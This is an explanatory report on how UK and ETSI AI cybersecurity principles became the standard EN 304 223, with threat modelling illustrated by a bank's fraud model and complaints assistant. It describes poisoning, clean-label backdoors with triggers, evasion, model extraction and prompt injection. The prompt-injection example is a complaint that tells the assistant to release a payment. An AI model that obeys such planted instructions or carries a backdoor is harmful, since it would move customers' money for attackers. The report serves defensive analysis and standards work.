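# How AI monitoring and risk-assessment principles become cybersecurity standards, and whether they change practice

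## What principles, standards and certificates are, and what AI security protects

AI security is the branch of cybersecurity that deals with attacks on artificial intelligence systems. Governments and international bodies have published principles under which the organisations that build and run these systems should assess threats, manage risks and monitor how the systems behave. Standards bodies turn some of those principles into numbered requirements, and laboratories, auditors and certification companies check whether a product or an organisation meets them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), published by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), describes AI security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system throughout its life. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information.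 Integrity means that information and the methods that process it stay accurate and complete. Availability means that the system works when an authorised user needs it.

### What an attacker can reach

A bank might train a fraud-detection model on several years of card payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn a payment's amount, place, time and merchant into a risk score. The bank blocks any payment whose score passes a set level. The bank might also build an assistant on a large language model, a system that reads and writes text. The assistant reads customers' complaints about blocked payments and can release a payment or freeze a card. An attacker could then target the training data, the weights, the inputs, the outputs or the tools that the assistant operates.

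Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the bank retrains its model every month, a gang could make hundreds of oddly patterned payments between its own accounts and never dispute them. The payments would enter the training data labelled "honest", and the gang could later use the same pattern with stolen cards. ETSI points out that such tampering can be very hard to detect because training sets are very large and often come from many sources. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in a 2025 talk that corrupting about 0.001% of the data can be enough to poison a generative model, the kind that produces text or images. In a set of 100 million documents, that is 1,000 documents.

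The model's weights are stored in a file, which an intruder on the bank's servers could replace, much as in a conventional break-in. A backdoor takes more preparation. The attacker plants a special pattern during training, then supplies the matching trigger once the model is in use. For example, a payment of one particular odd amount might always go through. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the model's inputs. A thief might split one large purchase into small ones at shops the victim often visits, until each score falls below the bank's limit.

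Attackers can also exploit a model's outputs. In model theft, also called model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. A fraudster could then rehearse fraud on the copy in private. Model inversion uses the outputs to infer sensitive facts about the training data, in this case customers' spending. A related attack, membership inference, reveals whether a particular record was in the training set.

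Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. A complaint to the bank might contain a line saying that the account holder has passed every check and telling the assistant to release the payment. The definition in ETSI's guide to applying its AI security requirements is broader and includes any prompt that exploits a weakness in the model to produce harmful output. The possible damage depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can release payments puts money at risk, while one that can only draft replies for a human to send might produce an embarrassing email.

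### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Conventional security mostly keeps intruders out and repairs faults in code. In the evasion attack above, the attacker steers the output by changing the input, without any intrusion or fault. The AI system "simply behaves as it should", in ETSI's words. Poisoned payments likewise reach the bank through its normal data feed, from account holders who are entitled to make them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces these weaknesses to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A model's behaviour comes from examples, so there may be no faulty line of code to patch. Language models add another difficulty because they receive both the operator's instructions and the customer's message as text.

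AI systems still need conventional security. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has argued that AI is essentially software, and that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, can reduce some of the risk if organisations get guidance on applying them to AI, though it conceded that this approach has limits. ETSI's stage-by-stage analysis fits that view fairly well. Of eight stages in the life of a machine-learning system, two (model design and software build) raise only the security problems that any software has, while the other six, from collecting data to upgrading the model, raise problems specific to machine learning.

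It is less certain how often attackers exploit those problems. ETSI regards many of the attacks in the research literature as academic, because nobody has had the motive or the reward to carry them out. But Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers and attackers have shown that such attacks work under real-world conditions, and that the attacks have steadily grown in sophistication and impact. ETSI's reasoning is unlikely to apply to a fraud-detection model, because attackers who evade it profit directly.

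### From principle to certificate

A principle is a general statement of what an organisation should achieve, with no test of whether it has done so. A code of practice, often written by a government, turns principles into more concrete expectations. A standard contains numbered clauses, called provisions, which a recognised body has adopted through a formal procedure. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements, and a certificate is an independent body's statement that it does.

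ETSI's 2025 standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, includes the principle "Design the AI system for security as well as functionality and performance." Few people would object to this principle or know how to check it. A more specific provision under it requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risks. An assessor can check the bank's assistant against this provision by listing everything it is able to do, comparing the list with its job, and asking why a tool for answering complaints needs to freeze cards. The standard is based on a voluntary UK government code. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the government, presented that code as the basis for a global standard at ETSI.

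Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe a similar sequence, from laws to standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and finally certification. In their example, a law may require AI systems to be fair. Before anyone can certify a system as fair, a standard has to define what fairness requires, a procedure has to set out how to assess it, and a tool has to measure it. They treat the procedure as a separate layer because a requirement does not explain how to test for it. Missing procedures were among the gaps they found when they applied the framework to fairness and AI incident reporting.

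### Who writes the documents and who checks

Governments write the laws and many of the principles and codes. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) lists the three European standards organisations designated by the EU: CEN, which covers most industries, CENELEC, for electrical technology, and ETSI, for telecommunications and computing. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) names the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as the international bodies. ISO and IEC publish many computing standards jointly, hence "ISO/IEC". NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and its AI guidance is voluntary. Agarwal and Nene count it among the standards organisations, but it is not a standardisation body under the EU's definitions.

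CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* divides assessors into three groups: the supplier itself (first party), a customer (second party) and an independent body (third party). Only a third party can certify. All three choose what to examine, gather evidence, review whether it is adequate, make a decision and issue a statement. CEN also requires standards to stay neutral about who carries out the assessment, so any rule on that normally belongs in a separate document. The same standard can therefore support a supplier's own declaration or an outside audit, and a buyer who hears that a product "conforms" still has to ask who assessed it.

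Accreditation is a check that testing laboratories and certification companies are competent, impartial and consistent. An accreditation body assesses laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, companies that certify products against ISO/IEC 17065, and companies that certify management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1. The accreditation body must itself meet ISO/IEC 17011, and in the EU a national accreditation body does this work. CEN notes that each accreditation has a scope, which lists the activities it covers. For example, accreditation to audit how firms manage information security does not show that a company can test a fraud model for backdoors.

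### "Shall", "should" and the kinds of document

Standards use three main verbs to show how binding each provision is. ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards* reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that an organisation is expected to follow unless it has a strong reason not to, and "may" for permissions. ETSI forbids its drafters to use "must" in place of "shall". Under one provision of EN 304 223, a firm that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. A firm that skips the assessment does not conform, but one that carries it out can still conform if it has a good reason to accept a provider that does not follow the standard.

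In a voluntary standard, "shall" binds only those who claim to conform, and a requirement that uses it can still be vague. ETSI tells its drafters that every requirement has to be testable, at least in theory. It gives the example of equipment that "shall respond immediately", which nobody can test until the drafter replaces "immediately" with "within 30ms". AI security provisions are seldom that specific. ETSI's own standard requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential, and two competent engineers could disagree about what is proportionate for a bank.

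The type of document matters as well, mostly because it determines who had to agree to the text.

| Document | Who approves it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI Technical Report | The ETSI committee that drafted it | Explanation only; no "shall" |
| ETSI Technical Specification | The ETSI committee that drafted it | Requirements that users need quickly |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards organisations | Requirements that national bodies then adopt as their own |
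| Harmonised standard | As for a European Standard, after a request from the European Commission | Technical detail for meeting an EU law |
| International standard | ISO, IEC or ITU | Requirements or guidance for use worldwide |

A Technical Specification can contain the same words as a European Standard, but far fewer people have to approve it. ETSI's *Understanding standards* explains that the committee that drafts a specification also approves it, whereas a European Standard needs approval from national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution in the UK.

 

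The adoption of EN 304 223 also required national bodies to publish or endorse it, and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, by 30 September 2026. International standards carry no such general duty, so countries can choose whether to adopt them.

### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Under European Union law, a document is a standard only if compliance with it "is not compulsory". Compliance is voluntary for every document in the table, but "voluntary" covers quite different situations.

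Sometimes "voluntary" means that an organisation is free to adopt a document and faces little consequence if it doesn't. NIST's guidance on attacks is voluntary in this sense, at least as written.

A document can also be legally voluntary but expected by customers. ETSI observes that buyers often use a standard to set the technical terms of a contract. Under the due diligence provision in EN 304 223, a bank that follows the standard should ensure that its outside providers follow it too. A small company that sells fraud-detection software to banks may then lose sales if it doesn't conform, even though no law requires it to.

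In its narrowest sense, a standard is one accepted way of meeting a law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that it meets those requirements. EN 304 223 did not begin with that status. When the Estonian standards body, EVS, adopted it in December 2025, the catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) listed no related directives or regulations.

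### Security and wider safety

Security means protecting a system against people who want to subvert it, while safety in the wider sense means protecting people against what the system does, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. For example, the bank's model might block honest customers from one district far more often than those from other districts because the old data reflected old prejudices. Those customers are harmed even though nobody attacked the model, and fairer data and a working appeals process would help them more than access controls.

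Specialists in AI security generally keep the two apart. ETSI says that bias is not necessarily a security issue and places explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a decision, closer to trust than to security. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures, such as inaccuracy, that involve no adversary. Broad principles and laws cover more. Agarwal and Nene, for example, include safety, non-discrimination, privacy and human rights among the aims of their top layer. So when a general principle about managing risk becomes a security standard, the standard usually covers only part of what the principle did, and a bank could meet every security provision while its model still treated that district badly.

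AI security overlaps with preventing other kinds of harm. ETSI's problem statement describes a chatbot released in 2016 that was posting offensive messages within hours, after internet trolls had manipulated it. This was an attack that caused social harm. Similarly, an assistant with more permissions than its job requires can do damage because of an attacker's prompt or its own mistake, and tighter permissions limit the damage in both cases.

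The overlap is greatest in monitoring. If the fraud model starts to miss a certain kind of theft, the cause may be poisoning or drift, which is a change over time in the model's inputs or behaviour, perhaps because customers have begun to shop differently. ETSI names both causes in the same recommendation on analysing logs, and the bank's staff would at first see much the same fall in performance in either case.

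## How a government code of practice became a European standard

ETSI's recommendation that operators look for drift and poisoning in their logs grew out of guidance that cybersecurity agencies had published two years earlier. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidelines on building AI systems securely. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code in May 2024 and a final code in January 2025. ETSI published the code's contents as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. British officials had done most of the work of making the text more precise before ETSI took it up. ETSI's procedures mostly added wider approval and formal status.

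### The guidelines and the G7 code

Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines describe what a well-run provider of AI systems does, and address the provider as "you". Under the heading "Monitor your system's behaviour", for example, the agencies wrote that "you measure the outputs and performance of your model and system". The guidelines do not separate requirements from advice. It is also not always clear who "you" refers to when one company trains a model and another deploys it.

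DSIT based its draft code on these guidelines. Eight of the draft's twelve principles repeated the guidelines' headings word for word.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, also produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks in which the UK took part. Its influence on the standard is harder to see. DSIT and later ETSI cited it under five principles, including those on threats and monitoring, but a firm can conform to the standard without reading it. The citations also do not reliably show where the wording came from. For example, the monitoring principle repeats a heading from the guidelines but does not cite them, although it does cite the G7 code.

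### From guidelines to numbered clauses

DSIT argued that businesses needed a clear minimum standard for AI security. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* cited a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure whether they did. Advice was already plentiful, as a literature review had found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. There was less evidence of actual harm, as a risk assessment identified 22 examples of attacks on AI but only a few were from real life.

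The department proposed to write a voluntary code and then use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI. It already had a 2018 code for connected consumer devices. The new draft kept much of the guidelines' substance, but DSIT numbered each expectation, adopted the standards bodies' "shall" and "should", and assigned most of the expectations to a role. A developer creates or adapts an AI system, while a system operator deploys and maintains it. The bank in the earlier example, which trained its own fraud model, would be both.

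Two of the expectations on monitoring show what this achieved.

| | Guidelines, 2023 | Draft code, May 2024 | Final code and EN 304 223, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | "You" log inputs, such as prompts | System operators "should log all inputs and outputs" | System operators "shall log system and user actions" |
| Watching for change | "You" look for "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security" | Operators and developers "should" look for sudden or gradual changes | Same as the draft |

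Logging went from a recommendation to a requirement, but what operators have to log became less specific. "System and user actions" replaced "inputs and outputs", a phrase that DSIT said had confused some respondents. A bank can easily check whether it has logged every prompt and reply, but it has to decide for itself which "system and user actions" count. The expectation about changes in behaviour now names a responsible party and an action, but otherwise it hardly changed in two years. None of the texts specifies how large a change should cause concern.

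### What the consultation showed

DSIT collected views from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and received 123 responses. According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 who answered the main question supported the plan for a code and a standard, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

These figures show broad goodwill, but agreeing that someone should monitor a system is easier than agreeing on how. When DSIT asked whether the draft's actions gave enough detail to improve security, only 45% of 107 respondents said yes, while 32% said no. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common comment was a request for more detail. The government nevertheless wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient. It gave two reasons for not adding sub-provisions: this support,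 and its wish to avoid making the code prescriptive. It put the extra detail in Sotiropoulos's implementation guide instead.

Few of the respondents were from European countries other than the UK, although the text would become a European standard. Of the 72 that said where their organisation had its headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and only 7%, or about five organisations, elsewhere in Europe. DSIT also gathered views through workshops. NCSC's slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists 12 of them.

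Several changes made the final text less specific. The draft required organisations to review their AI security training material at least every six months, and the final code requires them to do so "regularly". DSIT also dropped a recommendation to use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents had found the testing provisions too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

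The provision on public training data became less ambitious but easier to check. The draft required developers to validate that such data would not compromise their security. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) instead requires them to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. Its stated reason is that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. An assessor can ask to see a record of sources, whereas nobody can realistically show that 100 million documents are free of poisoned data.

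Other provisions became stronger. Developers now "shall" release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a bank can check that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. The number of provisions containing a "shall" rose from 43 of 73 in the draft to 49 of 72 in the final code.

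The government misreported one of these changes in its response, which said that provision 3.4 had become a "shall". Under provision 3.4 of the published code, developers and operators "should" continuously monitor and review their infrastructure. The provision that became a "shall" was the one on applying controls to the risks that a firm has identified. Anyone who read only the government's response would think that the code required continuous monitoring.

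### Objections and replies

Cost was the most common worry. Of 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected financial or other effects, though very few gave figures. Some respondents also called particular principles too burdensome, including those on documentation and monitoring. DSIT cut back the principle on human responsibility most heavily. The draft required effective safeguards around a model's outputs, but the final code instead recommends designing systems so that humans can oversee them.

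The government also replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. That is plausible for a bank but less obvious for a small company whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, and the government offered no figures for either. The implementation guide, which DSIT intended particularly for small and medium-sized firms, is a more practical answer, but firms would still need skilled staff, whom some respondents expected to have trouble finding.

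The draft required developers to tell end-users about new model functions and let them opt out. Respondents said this would be difficult for open-source projects, whose developers publish models for anyone to download and often do not know who is using them. DSIT replaced the requirement with a duty on system operators to tell users about security updates. DSIT also acknowledged that some provisions for developers apply less to open-source models, but the code does not list these provisions, so developers have to consult the guide.

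Other respondents saw no need for a new standard, or wanted the government to concentrate on work in the US, the EU and other standards bodies. DSIT also expected organisations that followed the AI code to follow its codes on software and cyber governance, and some respondents found the number of codes confusing. The government promised to keep working with other standards bodies. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has since mapped the standard's requirements to NIST's AI cybersecurity profile and to Singapore's guidelines. These mappings help firms reuse their work, but firms still have to deal with several documents.

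Some critics thought the plan was too weak and wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. The government replied that most respondents supported its approach and that it would focus on the standard.

### What ETSI's approval added

DSIT preferred ETSI because industry has "a key role" there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. Under ETSI's *Standards making process*, a new piece of work needs the support of at least four members. TS 104 223 appeared less than three months after the UK code. This stage gave the code a specialist committee's agreement and ETSI's name, but it placed no duties on national standards bodies.

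ETSI (2025) said the committee included representatives of international organisations, government bodies and cybersecurity experts, but named only its chair, Scott Cadzow. Only ETSI members can take part in such a committee, and the more than 900 members include large and small companies, universities and governments. Industry's role attracted DSIT, but it also lets companies that sell AI help write the requirements for it. These companies bring expertise that officials may lack, but they also have an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet.

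The NCSC's slides link the upgrade to a European Standard with the aim of alignment with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The final decision passed from the committee to national standards organisations, which consulted people in their own countries and voted on the text from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Each country has one vote, weighted as ETSI's members have agreed, and a draft passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes cast. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* reports that the AI Standards Hub, a government-backed forum in the UK, held an online session on 6 November. European organisations that represent groups such as small firms and consumers could send comments but could not vote.

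This is a broader kind of consensus. ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require everyone to agree. The consultation seems to have changed very little. ETSI holds a second vote if its committee makes technical changes after the first vote, but the history of EN 304 223 shows only one vote, and ETSI adopted the standard on the day that voting closed.

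European Standards impose duties on national standards bodies, though not on companies. While ETSI prepares a European Standard, these bodies must normally observe a "standstill" by not starting national work that could prejudice it. After adoption, they must give the text the status of a national standard. Serbia's standards body, for example, published ETSI's text on 31 March 2026.

The route also determined who could vote. Partly because of concern about Chinese and American companies' influence at ETSI, the EU changed its law in 2022 so that only standards bodies from the European Economic Area decide on standards that the European Commission requests. The British Standards Institution (BSI) would have had no vote on such a standard. ETSI's members proposed EN 304 223 themselves, so BSI could take part. However, ETSI uses this procedure only for standards that are not harmonised, so following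 EN 304 223 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### How little the text changed

The UK code and EN 304 223 have the same 13 principles and the same provisions, with nearly identical wording. ETSI kept "shall" and "should" where DSIT had used them. It renumbered the provisions, so provision 12.2 of the code became 5.4.2-2 in the standard, and changed "your system" to "the system" in the titles. It also extended the definition of a system operator to cover ongoing maintenance, and added notes on how developers and operators relate to the roles in the AI Act.

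ETSI edited the text so lightly that traces of earlier versions remain. One definition still refers to "the voluntary Code". One provision directs readers to clause 5.2.2 for requirements on open source, but that clause contains none. DSIT's 2024 draft had a similar cross-reference, which the final UK code left out. These small errors suggest that nobody checked the text line by line, either in the committee or during the national consultations.

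### Counting "shall" and "should"

ETSI says the standard has 72 provisions, and a hand count of the published text confirms this. Of these, 49 contain a requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Four of the 49 also contain a recommendation, including the provision on due diligence for outside providers.

| Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
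| 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 |
| 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| 11. Updates | 4 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 |

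The requirements are most common where AI security resembles ordinary security, such as keeping an inventory of assets or checking suppliers. They are much rarer for human oversight, testing and monitoring, where organisations have to judge how a model behaves. For monitoring, the only requirement is to keep logs, and analysing them is a recommendation. Requirements are probably rarer in these areas partly because there are fewer agreed methods, as respondents said about red teaming. Complaints about burden probably contributed too, at least for human responsibility.

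A count like this weights major and minor duties equally and ignores the conditions under which they apply. For example, the one requirement under the human responsibility principle applies only where human oversight is one of the controls that reduce a risk. A firm that relies on other controls could meet that principle without having to satisfy any requirement.

The count also doesn't reflect how precise each requirement is. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, without specifying which attacks or how often the system may fail. By contrast, the standard only recommends that developers record the web address of each page they use for training and when they obtained it, although this would be easy to check. Hall's description of the standard as turning principles into "clear, testable requirements" is fair for the provision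 on hashes, but not for the one on withstanding attacks. ETSI's guidance on assessing conformity is in a separate document, TS 104 216.

ETSI's announcement was more confident than the standard itself. In the announcement (ETSI, 2026), Cadzow said organisations could have "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". In the standard, ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls.

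### Whether the UK code has caught up

When DSIT published its code, it promised to update the text to mirror ETSI's standard, EN 304 223. As of May 2026, the web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) listed no update since 31 January 2025. The delay has little effect on what a firm has to do, because the provisions are almost the same. DSIT has also begun to promote the ETSI standard, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade association techUK. A customer in Estonia or Serbia will find only EN 304 223, not the UK code, in its national catalogue.

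## Turning "assess the threats and manage the risks" into a procedure

Principle 3 of EN 304 223, "Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to the AI system", has seven provisions. A firm that follows them builds a threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, by what means and with what effect. It then chooses controls, warns others about the threats that remain, and repeats the exercise as the system changes. ETSI specified who must do each step and sometimes when, but left firms to judge how much risk is acceptable.

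### The seven provisions

| Provision | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and operators analyse threats and manage risks. Threat models cover AI-specific attacks and get regular reviews. | "Shall" for the analysis, "should" for the rest |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | They repeat the process when they add or update a setting or configuration option. | "Shall" |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers manage the risks of functions that the system does not need. | "Shall" |
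| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators apply controls, weighing cost and their own risk tolerance. | "Shall" |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators tell end-users. | "Shall", with "should" for the details |
| 5.1.3-3 | Operators obtain assurance from outside parties that are responsible for a risk. | "Should" |
| 5.1.3-4 | Developers and operators continuously monitor and review their infrastructure. | "Should" |

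The first provision gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks that a threat model should address. It omits prompt injection and evasion, the attack a card thief is most likely to try against a fraud model. The list is only illustrative, but a firm that used it as a checklist would miss both. Reviews should be "regular", which in ETSI's implementation guide can mean anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to yearly checks for low-risk ones. A firm that rates its own system as low-risk can therefore review it less often.

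The second provision requires reassessment when a system changes, as well as on a schedule. ETSI's examples for a fraud model include changes to the detection threshold, the features the model uses, or a table of risky locations. If a bank wants to raise the score at which it blocks payments because customers have complained about false alarms, it must first consider that thieves will find it easier to stay below that score. The provision sets no minimum size of change, so a bank that adjusts its threshold every week must consider the risk every week, though a short checklist might be enough for most adjustments. ETSI's definition of threat modelling fits this provision badly, because it limits threat modelling to design and development, while the provision applies at any stage of a system's life.

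Superfluous functions matter because many firms buy general-purpose models and use only some of their features. A chatbot that answers written questions may run on a model that also accepts images, and an attacker could hide instructions in a picture. ETSI suggests blocking the unused inputs. The duty falls on developers, but a bank that customises a model it bought counts as a developer, so it cannot leave this to the seller.

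The provision on unresolved threats requires developers and operators to pass warnings down the supply chain. In ETSI's example, the developer of a fraud model warns operators that some evasion attacks may still succeed, so that the operators can watch incoming payments for suspicious patterns. The duty to tell end-users is harder to apply sensibly. If a bank's complaints assistant remains open to prompt injection, the bank has to tell the customers who use it, but the "detailed descriptions of the risks" that ETSI recommends could also help an attacker. The provision makes no exception for such cases, but the detail is only a recommendation, so the bank could probably give a general warning and still conform.

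ETSI does not specify how strong the assurance from outside parties has to be. Its guide suggests that a fraud-detection firm seek assurances from its data suppliers about how they handle training data, while a small organisation might send its suppliers a simple self-assessment checklist. The last provision recommends "continuous" review but ties it to the firm's appetite for risk. In ETSI's modest example, the supplier of a fraud model releases a version that resists evasion better, and the firm notices, retrains the new version on its own data and switches to it.

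### A threat model for the fraud detector

In one of the guide's four scenarios, a mid-size software company takes a freely available classification model, trains it further on transaction data and hosts the result as a fraud-detection system. If the bank from the earlier examples built its model the same way, all seven provisions would apply to it.

The bank first lists its assets, including the downloaded model, the payment records and their labels, the code that prepares the data, the retrained weights, the blocking threshold and the backups. It then draws how data moves between them. A payment arrives from a shop, the model scores it, and the bank blocks or allows it. The bank later adds the payment record to the training set, with a label that depends on whether the customer disputed the payment, and uses it in the monthly retraining that produces new weights. The drawing shows that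 outsiders can influence the model twice, once when they make a payment and again when the bank trains on it. ETSI therefore recommends that the threat model cover the development environment as well as the live system.

For each point where outside data enters, the bank looks up possible attacks in a catalogue. EN 304 223 cites the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue only as background reading, so the bank can use the 2025 edition, in which Vassilev and colleagues give each attack an identifier and describe the defences and their limits. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' techniques by purpose and links them to mitigations. The software security non-profit OWASP publishes the AI Exchange, which covers AI in general, and a "Top 10" list of risks for applications built on language models. ETSI points staff who work on fraud models to ATLAS and the AI Exchange,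 and those who work on chatbots to the Top 10.

No catalogue is complete. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared several catalogues on seven dimensions and gave only Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven. They judged that none of the others fully covered supply chains or systems with several agents and tools. The comparison partly promotes Cisco's framework, but using two catalogues takes little extra work.

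The bank then rates each attack, chooses a control and records the remaining risk. In the table below, the two High ratings follow ETSI's guide, which gives priority to poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks because they lead to costly fraud. The other ratings are illustrative.

| Attack and NIST identifier | Route to the bank's model | Rating | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) | Undisputed payments by a gang enter the retraining data | High | Limit the share of training data from linked accounts | A patient gang with many unconnected accounts |
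| Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | A thief varies purchases until they pass | High | Train on examples of such attacks | New patterns |
| Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | A fraudster makes many test payments and notes which ones the bank blocks | Medium | Limit attempts per card | Slow testing across many cards |
| Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | The downloaded model already contains a backdoor | Medium | Use trusted sources and test before use | A backdoor that the tests miss |
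| Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Someone who can see scores works out whose payments were in the training data | Low | Keep scores internal | Dishonest staff |

The catalogue helps most when it narrows down how an attack works. The gang in the earlier example authorised its own odd payments, so their "honest" labels are correct. The odd pattern serves as the trigger, which makes the attack a clean-label backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, and a limit on linked accounts makes it harder for the gang to supply them.

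The catalogue also shows why every row has something in the last column. Screening the training data for unusual examples works better against an attacker who controls much of the data than against a stealthy attack, such as one using a few hundred payments among millions. Training on attack examples makes a model harder to evade but usually less accurate on ordinary data, so the bank might block more honest customers. Checking the downloaded model's hash would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the developer's copy.

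ETSI suggests requiring a completed threat model before deployment is approved. It considers such a formal requirement unsuitable for small organisations and recommends reusable templates for them instead.

### What the cost clause allows

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, but lets them weigh what a control costs against how much risk they are willing to accept. The following figures are invented to show how this might work. A successful poisoning would cost the bank £2 million. A control that costs £100,000 a year would remove 80% of the risk. If *p* is the chance that a poisoning would succeed in a given year without the control, and there is at most one a year, then:

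- expected yearly saving = 0.8 × *p* × £2,000,000 = £1,600,000 × *p*
- break-even chance = £100,000 ÷ £1,600,000 = 6.25%

The control pays for itself only if the bank would otherwise expect a successful poisoning more often than about once in 16 years. An operator who puts the annual chance at 10% expects the control to save £160,000 a year and buys it. Another, with an identical system, puts the chance at 2%, expects to save £32,000 a year and doesn't buy it. Both have analysed the threat and weighed the cost, and both can conform. On a strict reading, the second operator still has to apply some control to the risk it has identified, but a much cheaper one would be enough.

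The break-even chance also depends on the other inputs. If the control removed only 40% of the risk, it would double to 12.5%. Risk tolerance can also justify departing from the calculation. A small lender that a £2 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay for the control even if it put the chance of that loss at 2%, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses.

There is a good case for this flexibility, since a fixed list of controls would make a shop with a simple chatbot pay for protection designed for banks. But flexibility works best when firms have decent estimates to put into the calculation, and they mostly lack them for attacks on AI. Researchers have evaded commercial products such as Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter, but Vassilev and colleagues classify these as demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible and give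 little idea of how often criminals attempt it. A bank can learn something about evasion from its fraud losses, but poisoning is harder to count because a successful attack may leave no obvious trace.

NIST's catalogue does not fill this gap. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to use AI given these attacks, and they make no recommendation on risk tolerance because it depends so heavily on the application.

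Assessors usually rely on judgement. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which applies risk assessment to AI benchmarks, says they assign likelihood scores using evidence, expert judgement and professional experience, without a statistical function. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a more disciplined method, in which assessors break a scenario into steps, choose one of nine likelihood levels, use test results or formal proofs where they can, and write down their reasons. An auditor could then see why one bank chose 10% and another 2%, though the frequencies would still be missing.

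### How far assessors agree

If likelihood and severity are matters of judgement, it matters whether competent people judge them similarly. The few relevant studies suggest that how much people agree depends heavily on what they are rating.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) had two assessors score security controls on a four-level scale. Their scores matched exactly in 60.0% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%, though picking levels at random would put them within one level 62.5% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.58 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate to good agreement on a fairly easy task, since the assessors judged the strength of each control from files and logs and did not have to estimate how often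 attacks would occur.

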